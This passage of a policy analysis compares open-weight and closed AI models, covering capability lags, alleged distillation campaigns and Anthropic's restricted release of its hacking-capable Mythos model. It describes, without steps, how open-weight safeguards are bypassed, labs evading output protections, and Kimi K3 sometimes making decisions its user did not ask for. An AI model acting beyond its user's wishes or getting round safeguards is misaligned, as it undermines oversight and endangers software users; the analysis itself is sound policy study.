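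| October 2025 | Epoch AI | Capabilities index | 3 months |
| Early 2026 | International AI Safety Report 2026 | Review of evidence | Under a year |
| May 2026 | CAISI | Many tests combined, DeepSeek V4 | 8 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Capabilities index | 4 months |
| About May 2026 | *How far behind are open models* | Thresholds, public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| About May 2026 | *How far behind are open models* | Thresholds, private tests | 8 to 10 months |
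| June 2026 | yaroslavvb | Artificial Analysis index 4.1, GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | Many tests combined, GLM-5.2 | 6 months overall, 4 in hacking |
| July 2026 | UK AISI | Hacking tasks and simulated networks | 4 to 7 months |
| July 2026 | Mowshowitz | Personal judgement of K3 | At least 4 months, probably 6 |
| September 2026 | Mozilla | Task lengths | 4.4 months |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI | Furniture assembly from photographs | About 7 months |
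| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Hacking index, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The International AI Safety Report, an assessment by a large international group of experts, gives a limit on the lag, and all the other estimates fall within it. Mozilla's report puts the lag at four months on two measures, but one of them is Epoch AI's average from May, so Mozilla's report adds only one new estimate.

The low estimates of the lag come mostly from indexes that draw heavily on well-known public tests. Private tests, and CAISI's tests of DeepSeek V4, found a lag about twice as long. Six months is probably a fair central estimate for the best open model in the second half of 2026, and three months looks too short. The lag shows no clear trend. UK AISI found that the lag in hacking was shrinking up to July, but Epoch AI's October estimate for a newer model is at the upper end of UK AISI's range.

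These lags are much shorter than the differences in compute would suggest, which helps the defenders of the claim. Moonshot got within roughly half a year of labs with more than a million chips by using about 20,000, and perhaps some Blackwells. But the followers have stayed several months behind for two years, through many releases, and no estimate here shows that they have caught up.

### Models the labs have not released

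All of these lags are counted from the day the public, or at least paying customers, could use the closed model, but the developer had it earlier. OpenAI announced o3 with test results on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025. An open model that matched o3 four months after its release would have been almost eight months behind the announcement, and further behind what OpenAI's researchers were using.

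Suppose a lab uses each new model internally for three months before releasing it, and an open model matches it four months after the release. The open model is then seven months behind what the lab's own staff have, though the lag measured from release is only four. At METR's doubling rate, a seven-month lag means the staff are using a model that can do tasks 3.8 times as long as the best open model can, compared with 2.2 times for a four-month lag. Open developers also use their models before release, and an early version of K3 wrote much of the code that made Moonshot's chips run faster. But the claim is about models anyone can download, so K3's lag runs until 27 July, when Moonshot published the weights.

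Safeguards also hide part of the gap. Claude Fable 5 refuses some requests, and in several tests a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered those requests instead. Fable 5's scores on those tests are for the product as sold, and may be lower than the model could achieve without restrictions. UK AISI and CAISI tested the American models with their safeguards switched off, which is one reason K3 looked further behind in their results than in Moonshot's.

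The measured lags also cover only abilities that labs chose to sell. Once o1 was on the market, DeepSeek knew that long reasoning worked and could study how o1 behaved. If a lab keeps an ability to itself and says little about it, followers have less information and might take longer than the lags in the table. Outsiders can only guess how much longer, because they don't know when the lab developed the ability.

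### Uneven performance

K3 matched or beat the best closed models on some tasks. It led on building websites and on SWE Marathon, and came within half a point of GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of command-line tasks. On GDPval-AA it was 92 Elo points below Fable 5, which on the usual Elo scale means judges would prefer Fable 5's work about 63% of the time. It could not turn any of the 41 browser flaws into full control of a machine. Moonshot admits to "a noticeable gap in user experience" and warns that K3 sometimes makes decisions its user did not ask for.

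Other open models have different weaknesses. Mozilla reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeds 89% of the time at finding several facts scattered through a million-token text, while DeepSeek's V4-Pro succeeds 41% of the time.

Long tasks tend to expose these weaknesses because errors accumulate. If one mistake ruins a 32-step task, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete the task 72% of the time, while one that gets each step right 97% of the time will complete it only 38% of the time. Two models can therefore perform almost equally on short questions but very differently on tasks that take a day. UK AISI did measure a longer lag on its simulated network than on its short tasks.

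Anyone who says an open model has matched the frontier needs to specify the task. A company choosing a model to build its website could reasonably have said in July 2026 that K3 had matched the frontier. A lab deciding how long to hold back a model that is good at hacking should care about the lag in hacking. The six to seven months Epoch AI measured in October are a better guide to that lag than the three-point gap on a general index.

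## The dispute over distillation

Moonshot got within about half a year of the leading labs while training on perhaps a thirtieth of the compute OpenAI used. Skilled engineering explains some of that. Anthropic, OpenAI and the American government say that Moonshot and other Chinese companies also trained their models on the outputs of Claude, GPT and other American models. If this distillation explains most of Moonshot's result, Moonshot did not get this close with chips alone, and the leading labs could slow their followers by withholding their models.

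### How a model learns from a stronger one

In its original technical sense, distillation means training a small model to match the probabilities a larger one assigns to every possible next word. Companies that sell access to a model don't reveal those probabilities, so a competitor has to train on the text the model generates. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Lambert says "synthetic data" would be a better name for this practice. He considers it arguably the most useful method researchers have for improving a model from day to day.

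A developer collects prompts and sends them to the stronger model, the teacher. The developer saves the answers and, if it can get them, the reasoning traces, which are the working a model writes before it answers. For agents, which carry out tasks on a computer, it saves transcripts of each command and its result. It then throws out the poor examples and trains its own model, the student, to predict the rest one token at a time. Developers call this training supervised fine-tuning.

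Distillation requires little data. Lambert estimates in *How distillation is used today* that a typical collection has around a million prompts, and says that good prompts are often harder to get than good answers. Epoch AI calculates that DeepSeek needed about 4 billion tokens to distil R1 into smaller models, less than a thousandth of the text it used to pretrain V3.

A teacher can also score the student's attempts at a task against a list of criteria, and the scores serve as the reward in reinforcement learning. This helps with tasks that no program can check, such as writing a report. Lambert doubts that followers do much of this with the strongest models, because it would cost too much and the scores are unreliable.

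Distillation is cheap because somebody else has already paid for the failed attempts. Consider DeepSeek's method for R1, in which a model writes 16 answers to each problem and learns only if some are right and some wrong. If the model solves a problem with probability p, the chance that a group contains at least one correct answer is

1 − (1 − p)¹⁶

A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts gets a correct answer in only 1.6% of its groups, so it learns nothing from the other 98%. If fine-tuning on a teacher's traces before reinforcement learning raises its success rate to one in ten, 81% of its groups contain a correct answer. A trace also gives the student a target for every token, whereas reinforcement learning gives it a single score for a whole answer.

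DeepSeek compared reinforcement learning with distillation on the same model, a 32-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen. After more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, the model scored 47% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition. When DeepSeek instead fine-tuned it on R1's answers, it scored 72.6%. Alibaba later reported that letting a larger model correct a smaller one's attempts used about a tenth as much compute as reinforcement learning. But both results depended on a stronger model that had already been built, and DeepSeek concluded that going beyond existing models would probably still require larger-scale reinforcement learning.

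### Measured gains

Distillation helps some student models far more than others. *The Distillation Game* (2026) fine-tuned Meta's small Llama-3.2-3B on traces from three closed models and tested it on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and MATH, a harder set, averaging the results over three runs.

| Training data | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Questions and final answers only | 3.4% | 11.3% |
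| Gemini 3 Flash Preview traces | 51.8% | 12.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 traces | 53.6% | 16.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini traces | 54.8% | 14.8% |

The large jump on GSM8K started from a score below 1%, which suggests that the untrained model was mostly failing to produce a usable answer. The student learned quickly from the traces but did not surpass the roughly 78% that Meta reported for its own finished version of the model. On MATH, training on the best traces raised the score only five points more than training on plain answers.

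A student model that is already good may gain nothing from distillation. *DistillGuard* (2026) trained a finished 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the outputs of a newer Qwen model twice its size. The student's score on MATH-500 went from 68.4% to 67.8%, and its coding score fell by three points. Training it on the answers alone, without the reasoning, lowered its mathematics score to 31.4%. The two models came from the same family, so the student may have had less to learn than it would from Claude.

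The student model's size also limits its performance. R1 scored 71.5% on the science questions of GPQA Diamond. According to Epoch AI, the Qwen students scored 62.1% with 32 billion parameters, 49.1% with 7 billion and 33.8% with 1.5 billion. The smallest still scored 83.9% on MATH, so distillation into a small model preserves a narrow skill much better than broad knowledge.

These students are all far smaller than Kimi K3. Training a frontier-sized model twice, once with a rival's outputs and once without, would settle the dispute, but nobody has published such an experiment. Anthropic says its research found significant gains from fewer exchanges than the Chinese labs collected, but it has not given the numbers.

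### Epoch AI's three routes

Epoch AI asks how a lab with a tenth of the leaders' compute might compensate. Such a gap is realistic, since Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. The lab could innovate faster, copy the leaders' methods, or learn from their models. Any of these methods has to help the lab with less compute more than it helps the leaders, because doubling everyone's efficiency leaves the tenfold gap unchanged.

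Innovating faster is the only route that could put the poorer lab ahead. Scarcity pushes engineers towards efficient designs, as it did at DeepSeek, and a lab with small training runs can take risks on unusual ideas. But testing ideas takes compute, and some of the best ones, including the Transformer (the network design behind modern language models), save more compute at larger scale. Rich labs can also pay more. Junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Epoch AI expects the innovation route to favour the rich labs, if it favours either.

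Copying methods helps a follower catch up, but rich labs copy too, and researchers move between rich and poor labs. Epoch AI has heard that Anthropic reproduced OpenAI's reasoning method about two weeks after OpenAI announced it. A lab with plenty of chips can use a borrowed idea sooner than one that has to wait for chips.

Using the leaders' models is the most promising route, because it clearly helps the weaker lab more. Epoch AI guesses that it reduces the compute needed by several times across a broad range of abilities, and by more if the follower cares about only a few. The evidence is thin. The Allen Institute's Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of their training tokens, but distillation was only part of its recipe, so it contributed at most a sixfold saving. OpenAI's mini models are another sign: people preferred GPT-5 to the much smaller GPT-5 mini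 only about 56% of the time, though the mini models are noticeably worse at recalling facts.

If distillation cuts the compute needed by a factor of three to six, a tenfold compute disadvantage shrinks to between 1.7 and 3.3 times. GPT-6 Astra's estimated training compute was 25 to 34 times Kimi K3's, and the same reduction would shrink that gap to between 4 and 11 times. Distillation could therefore explain a good part of Moonshot's result, but a lot would still have to come from its engineers' work.

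### The accusations

In January 2025, just after R1 came out, OpenAI and Microsoft began investigating whether DeepSeek had trained on ChatGPT's outputs. In February 2026, according to DEV Community, a site for programmers, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek had hidden behind third-party services to extract outputs from OpenAI's models. Lawfare notes that Google reported an attack of 100,000 queries on Gemini the same month.

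In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June it accused Alibaba of collecting 28.8 million more through almost 25,000 accounts, according to *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the Washington think tank SCSP. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published in September 2026, covers seven companies and much larger numbers.

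| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September | Period of the September figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not accused | 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Z.ai | Not accused | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not accused | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
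| MiniMax | 13 million | No figure | |
| SenseTime | Not accused | No figure; bought transcripts from resellers | |

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies allegedly used resellers who run thousands of accounts under false identities. Anthropic says it traced the February campaigns through internet addresses, account records and reports from other companies. Some records matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

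The September totals include more than training data. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek also passed some customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers, and kept at least some of the answers for training. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 such requests in one ten-day period.

The American government has gone further. In an April memo, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Chinese companies of industrial-scale campaigns (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). In September the NSA, CISA and FBI published an advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), naming six companies: the four Anthropic had accused by June, plus Z.ai and StepFun. The agencies call distillation the "core" of these companies' strategy rather than a supplement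 to it.

That is a much stronger claim than Anthropic's, and its details give reason for doubt. The agencies write that between late 2024 and mid-2025 DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 on data from models including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in September, months after the original V3 and R1 were public. The agencies may have meant later updates to V3 and R1, but the dates still don't fit, because GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 both came out after mid-2025.

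The agencies also say that Moonshot used a significant amount of Claude Fable 5 data to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 came out only weeks before K3, and Lambert thinks that left too little time for the data to matter. Anthropic mentions Opus but not Fable in its own account of Moonshot's campaign. The agencies may have secret evidence, but their published evidence doesn't establish that distillation played a central role.

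China's foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded and credited the country's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance" (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). The commerce ministry argued that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted, the state-run Global Times reported (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Neither ministry addressed the account records. Alibaba did not answer the newspaper's questions in June (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*).

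The charge of a double standard has some force. Anthropic itself agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case over the books it trained on (Fortune, 2026). Western entrants also learn from other companies' models. Thinking Machines started Inkling's fine-tuning with data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*. But Moonshot had published that model for anyone to use, while Anthropic and OpenAI forbid competitors to train on their outputs.

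### Amodei's limit and Lambert's objections

In a July 2026 Anthropic statement on open weights, Amodei wrote that distillation can bring Chinese models to within a few months of the American frontier but cannot make them equal or better. A follower can't copy a model until the model exists, and the follower then needs time to collect data and train. The measured lags of three to ten months fit this explanation, but followers could also lag that much because they had fewer chips, even if they copied nothing.

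Lambert disagrees with Amodei about how far distillation can take a model. In his February Interconnects article, he points out that Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet model was once ahead of the larger Opus. He believes this was largely because Anthropic had distilled Sonnet well from versions of Opus. A student model can surpass its teacher if its developer improves it further after distillation. Lambert thinks it possible but unlikely that a Chinese lab will overtake the leaders this way. Amodei's limit is therefore a reasonable prediction while the leaders have far more compute for reinforcement learning, but distillation itself does not impose that limit.

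Lambert also doubted that the February campaigns had achieved much. He considered DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible. He estimated that the Moonshot and MiniMax exchanges might amount to 150 to 400 billion tokens, which could meaningfully improve a model's post-training. For comparison, the whole fine-tuning set for Olmo 3 had 20 billion tokens. Turning such data into a better model is still a research problem, because outputs from a strong model sometimes make the model trained on them worse. At the same 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would come to between 1.5 and 3.8 trillion tokens. The September figures make it harder to dismiss the campaigns as experiments.

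By July, Lambert's objections were mainly political. He wrote that Anthropic had shared "minimal technical evidence" while recommending policies that would hurt its competitors, and he called the campaign regulatory capture, in which a company shapes rules to protect its own business. He argued that if a model is so powerful that open versions of it are dangerous, its developer should be able to secure its own service or else not offer the model that way.

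Anthropic's September report partly answers this by describing each company's campaign in some detail. Outsiders still cannot check the records, and they do not show how much any Chinese model improved. Lambert's point about Anthropic's interest also stands, though Anthropic could still be right. In Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, he accepts that some Chinese labs break into American services to extract more than they should, and he wants this stopped. But he objects to the phrase "distillation attack" because it gives a bad name to a technique that academics and small companies depend on.

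The evidence partly supports him on security. Anthropic now shows users a summary of Claude's reasoning instead of the original and makes suspicious accounts verify their identity. Z.ai tried to copy hacking skills from Fable 5, but gave up after finding that the safeguards spoiled the results. It then turned to an older Claude model and another American lab's best model because their protection was weaker. Securing one lab's service therefore may not stop a follower that can copy from others.

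Technical defences also have limits. In *The Distillation Game*, student models still learned something from summaries. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) reports better results from letting the teacher model reason normally and then rewriting its trace into poor training material, which made even fairly capable students worse. Asking the teacher for unhelpful reasoning had almost no effect, and the students stayed within 3% of those trained on clean traces.

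### Dependent and independent followers

A dependent follower needs each new generation of the leaders' models to build its own next generation. An independent follower may use those models for convenience but could do without them. If the leading labs stopped releasing models, a dependent follower would soon slow down near the level of the last model it could access, while an independent one would keep improving.

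Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, argues that the Chinese labs are independent. Beren works at Zyphra, an AI developer that also trains on other models' outputs. In his view, such data only gives a model a start, and most of its ability then comes from reinforcement learning on its own attempts. DeepSeek's R1-Zero learned to reason without that start. Western labs pay companies such as Scale and Mercor for worked solutions from human experts, and China has plenty of experts too. Chinese labs copy models because that is cheaper and easier than managing people.

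The training recipes that labs publish mostly support his view. According to Interconnects, Z.ai trained GLM-5 with fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning for reasoning, for agents and for general use. Microsoft built MAI-Thinking-1 by training specialist models with reinforcement learning and then combining what they had learned, and it deliberately avoided using reasoning from another company's models. Beren doubts that Microsoft removed every trace of such reasoning from its data, since these traces are all over the internet. Lambert similarly thinks distillation matters less as labs do more reinforcement learning, and is most useful when a lab enters an unfamiliar field, such as research-level physics.

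The history of the gap is also evidence against heavy dependence on distillation. According to SCSP's reading of Epoch AI's capabilities index, the gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then rose to about 9 by November 2025. Most of the catching up happened before the very large distillation campaigns that Anthropic describes. SCSP, which wants a tougher response to distillation, acknowledges that the scores cannot separate the effects of copying from those of Chinese engineering.

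Beren says the hard part of reinforcement learning is building varied tasks and reliable graders, which each lab has to do for itself. However, Anthropic reports that Alibaba used Claude to help develop its reinforcement learning environments, and that Z.ai used it to write tasks, solutions and tests and to judge its models' outputs. If so, Beren's argument is weaker, because followers were getting help with the work he thinks they do alone. Losing Claude would then slow their engineering somewhat, as well as depriving them of a starting set of examples, although other coding models could make up for part of the loss.

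Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that closing off the leaders' models would cause a temporary setback, mainly for independent start-ups, because the big technology companies have their own data. It is doubtful that the big companies would be hurt less, because Alibaba ran the largest distillation campaign Anthropic has measured, so even a rich company evidently found copying worthwhile.

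If distillation saves a factor of three to six in compute and the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls fourfold a year, as Amodei guessed, a follower that lost access to the leaders' models would be set back by roughly 10 to 16 months. The setback would be 6 to 10 months if its compute also grew as DeepSeek's did between V3 and V4, threefold in sixteen months. Both estimates assume that the follower's methods would keep improving at the same rate without the leaders' models, which the two sides dispute.

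If new models were withheld, followers would still have Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 as teachers, and Lambert notes that the strongest model is often not the best teacher. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030* (Matsuoka, 2026) estimates that a frontier training run costs about $1.5 billion in 2026. In its model, reproducing the previous frontier through reinforcement learning and distillation on top of open models costs about a fortieth of that, or just under $40 million, so withholding new models would do little to stop anyone from reaching last year's level.

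The best Chinese labs are probably between the two types, but closer to independent. They can train reasoning models by themselves, but they have saved compute by distilling from the leaders' models, so the 20,000 GPUs behind Kimi K3 probably understate the compute it took to build. A leading lab that holds a model back could therefore add months to its followers' lag, provided that its competitors do not sell those followers access to one nearly as good.

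## Claude Mythos and restricted access to a dangerous capability

Claude Mythos Preview is the best-known case of a lab holding back a model because of what it could do. Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026 but judged it too good at breaking into software for general release, and gave it only to organisations that would use it for defence. If the argument for open models is right, this restriction could only delay the arrival of a similar model that anyone could download. An open-weight model that came close in one important respect appeared less than five months later, and the value of that delay depends on how defenders used it.

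### What Mythos could do

A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that an attacker could take advantage of, and an exploit is code that does so. Earlier models were far better at finding vulnerabilities than at exploiting them. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that they were most worried by Mythos's ability to build small exploits and join them into a complete attack.

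In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested how well Mythos and Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model, could exploit flaws in the Firefox browser. Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos produced 181 working exploits. The team also ran both models on about a thousand open-source projects and graded the worst crash each model could cause, from a simple failure to full control of the program. Mythos took full control of ten fully patched targets, while Opus 4.6 did not take full control of any.

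Anthropic also used Mythos to look for zero-days, flaws that the software's developers don't know about. The researchers put a program and its source code on an isolated computer and asked the model to find a vulnerability. They ran many copies at once, each starting from a different file, and had another copy review the results. A thousand such runs on OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, cost less than $20,000 and found several dozen problems. One was a 27-year-old error in how OpenBSD tracks sent data that the other machine has not yet acknowledged. The error let anyone who could connect to a machine crash it. The run that found it cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it.

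Anthropic had not trained Mythos specifically to do this. Carlini and colleagues attribute the ability to general improvements in coding and reasoning. If that is right, any lab that follows Anthropic and trains a model that is good enough at programming will also get one that is good at hacking, even if it doesn't intend to.

Tests by UK AISI, a British government body, largely supported Anthropic's claims about Mythos. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded on 73% of expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first to complete the institute's simulated attack on a company network, the 32-step test that UK AISI later gave Kimi K3. Mythos finished it in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. In May, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly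 in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported that a newer version finished it in six of ten attempts and completed a second simulation that the first version had failed. Neither simulated network had defenders, so the results don't show that Mythos could break into a well-protected company.

### Who got access

Anthropic named eleven partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the security firm CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation, and extended access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists the work the company expected them to do: searching their own and open-source code for flaws, testing finished programs without seeing the source code, securing the computers their staff use, and attacking their own systems to find weaknesses.

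Anthropic promised participants up to $100 million in free usage, after which they would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. At the cost of the OpenBSD search, $100 million would pay for equally thorough searches of about 5,000 projects. It also gave $4 million to organisations that look after open-source software, whose maintainers are often volunteers.

The choice of partners makes sense, because a single fix in Windows, Linux or a major browser protects an enormous number of people. But it left most of the world's security staff without the tool. The independent developer Simon Willison still thought the restriction was justified. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, Willison (2026) took seriously Anthropic's argument that the industry needed time to prepare.

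Anthropic intended to limit access to a few dozen organisations only temporarily. It wanted to release models of this class widely once it had safeguards that could detect and block their most dangerous outputs, and said it would try these safeguards first on a less capable Opus model. On 6 October it opened a larger programme that security professionals can apply to join. The programme has three levels of access and includes Mythos 5.1, a successor to the model Anthropic announced in April.

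### What publishing the weights changes

Anthropic can restrict Mythos because every request goes through computers that it or a partner controls. It can check who is asking, look for signs of an attack, refuse requests, close accounts, repair failed safeguards and withdraw the model. UK AISI points out that a developer who publishes the weights gives up these options permanently. The International AI Safety Report 2026 agrees and adds that misuse becomes harder to trace because people can run the model where nobody monitors it.

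Anyone with the weights can also remove the safeguards. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in tests, simple techniques got past the safeguards on Z.ai's GLM-5.3 between 64% and 100% of the time. A developer can publish a safer version later, but nobody has to install it, and the old copies still work.

The security researcher Joshua Saxe considers criminals' ability to use a model privately the main danger. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, he argues that no single task, such as finding zero-days, holds most criminal groups back, and that they would benefit from a private assistant for the whole job of getting into a network, staying there and spreading. Anthropic has been able to publish accounts of criminals and spies using Claude in this way because it sees what its customers ask for. Z.ai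 cannot see what people ask a model running on someone else's server. By Saxe's argument, a criminal may therefore find a weaker private model more useful than a stronger monitored one.

Restricted access therefore lasts only until one developer publishes equivalent weights:

time bought = date of the first open equivalent − date of the restricted release

This is the lag for one ability rather than for models in general. The time is useful only if defenders have the model while attackers don't. If Anthropic had withheld Mythos from everyone, it would have delayed attackers without helping defenders prepare. The formula also assumes that no other lab sells a similar closed model with weaker checks. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which showed a comparable jump in UK AISI's tests that April, could have shortened the window considerably. But OpenAI, like Anthropic, requires organisations to register before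 they can use its most capable models for writing exploits, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

### Whether an open model has caught up with the original Mythos

In June, people began to announce that open-weight models had matched Mythos. SecureWorld's *Alert* reported that GLM-5.2 had just equalled it at finding bugs, but government tests did not support so broad a claim. On short hacking tasks, UK AISI found GLM-5.2 about level with Opus 4.6, which Mythos had clearly outperformed. Kimi K3 did better in July, but UK AISI and CAISI still found it five steps short of Mythos's average on the simulated network.

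GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced on 14 August, came much closer. Unlike Anthropic, Z.ai had trained its model specifically for this work, by letting it practise on security tasks in controlled environments. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, and beat Claude Fable 5, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) notes that the model did less well than Western models on other security and coding tests.

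Anthropic then concluded that GLM-5.3 wrote exploits almost as well as Mythos Preview. Le Fil IA's *Anthropic affirme que GLM-5.3, le modèle open-weight de Zhipu, égale presque Claude* (2026) reports that CAISI's tests confirmed this. Anthropic favours tighter control of such models and gains from making GLM-5.3 look dangerous, but it also had to admit that a rival gives away something nearly as good as its most closely guarded product. Japan's AI Safety Institute, another government body, reported on 30 October that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as GLM-5.2 at developing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

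GLM-5.3 did less well in broader tests. The security firm Irregular gave it thirteen multi-stage attacks to carry out, and it completed three at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that this was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, but still behind the leading models. Epoch AI measured a lag, reported in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, that puts GLM-5.3 level with the closed models of January or February 2026, when Mythos was not yet public.

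By December 2026, an open-weight model had nearly matched the original Mythos at writing exploits, a finding with government support. It probably had not matched Mythos at carrying out a whole attack through a network. In the tests described here, Kimi K3 still had the best open-weight result from UK AISI on that task. Lambert's October claim that GLM-5.3 crosses the Mythos threshold "by all measures" is too strong.

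Z.ai also restricted access briefly. It gave GLM-5.3 to selected security partners first and withheld the weights for two weeks, until about 28 August. Anthropic had announced Mythos 143 days before that date, so its restriction gave partners a head start of a little under five months on writing exploits. Some partners had been using Mythos for several weeks before the announcement, so their head start was closer to six months.

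Closed models also improved in that time. UK AISI built a harder simulated network, called Zero Energy, with stronger security and no route that the designers deliberately left open. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026) reports that both Astra models broke into it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Defenders with access to the newest closed models still have better tools than an attacker with GLM-5.3. But they have to expect an open model with Astra's abilities at some point, and each new jump in capability starts another period before open models catch up.

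### What defenders did with five months

Anthropic had found thousands of flaws by April, and Fasano and colleagues put the total found through Project Glasswing at more than 10,000.

Fixing the vulnerabilities was slower than finding them. When Anthropic made its announcement, the developers responsible had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities that Mythos had found. The delay began with Anthropic, which paid security professionals to check the serious reports by hand so that maintainers wouldn't get too many false alarms. The professionals agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 reports they reviewed. But a model can write reports much faster than people can check them, and then a maintainer has to write a fix and users have to install it.

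Under its disclosure rules, Anthropic gives developers up to 135 days after reporting a flaw before it publishes the details. A developer who received a report on 7 April had until 20 August, eight days before the GLM-5.3 weights came out. For any flaw reported after mid-April, the deadline fell after attackers could download the model.

A published fix can help attackers for a while because it shows them where the flaw was. Epoch AI used such a fix to get GLM-5.3 to attack Firefox users who had not yet received it. Browsers update themselves within days or weeks, but security cameras, door controls and building systems may go years without an update. A specialist interviewed by SecureWorld expects cheap open models to do the most damage in those systems.

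Many vulnerabilities were still undiscovered in August. Z.ai says GLM-5.3 found 2,436 in 269 projects, of which it rated 1,097 as medium or high severity, and that some were about 40 years old. This suggests that the 10,000 discoveries were a modest share of the total. It doesn't mean that Anthropic's partners did poor work, because the vulnerabilities may be in projects they hadn't searched. In late October developers disclosed so many critical flaws, including ones in the coding platform GitLab, that people began to call the month "Black October".

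The head start was therefore real for the few dozen organisations that had it and for the users of their software, but it was far too short to repair software in general. The figure of 10,000 is the number of flaws found. A repair protects people only once it is installed on their own machines, and certainly fewer than 10,000 of the flaws had been repaired there by the end of August.

### Lambert's reply

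Nathan Lambert responded to the alarm within days in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*. He reminded readers that people had called open models extremely dangerous when OpenAI withheld GPT-2 in 2019 and again when it released GPT-4 in 2023, though the alarm subsided both times.

That record is a good reason to distrust vague warnings, but it is weak evidence about Mythos. The earlier fears concerned disinformation and help with biological weapons, and nobody could point to a finished product. Anthropic, by contrast, had working exploits for programs that people use every day. Lambert concedes most of this, calling the danger to computer systems "far more tangible" than the earlier ones and admitting that hacking might be the point beyond which releasing weights is hard to justify.

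He calls it a blessing that open models reproduce a closed lab's abilities 6 to 18 months later, because the delay leaves time to watch what the new models do. But he opposes both a general restriction on open models and relying on one private company to decide how safe the world's infrastructure is. GLM-5.3 arrived sooner than the 6 months at the low end of his range, at least for writing exploits.

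Lambert also argued that many people could download a model the size of Mythos but far fewer could run it, because of the cost. He guessed that Mythos had about 8 trillion parameters, and that running a model of that size would take on the order of 100 H100s and cost about $10,000 a day.

The arithmetic is sound. At 8 bits per parameter, 8 trillion parameters take up 8,000 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so exactly 100 of them can hold the weights, leaving no room for the text the model is working on. Renting 100 chips for $10,000 a day works out to $4.17 per chip-hour, about twice the price used for training runs above but plausible for someone renting a small number of chips. The parameter count is the weak point, because Lambert inferred it from Mythos's price and warned readers not to treat it as fact.

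The table applies the same calculation to two open models that came later.

| Model | Parameters | H100s needed to hold the weights | Rent per day at $2 per chip-hour | Rent per day at $4.17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos, as Lambert guessed | 8 trillion | 100 | $4,800 | $10,000 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 35 | $1,680 | $3,500 |
| GLM-5.3 | 320 billion | 4 | $192 | $400 |

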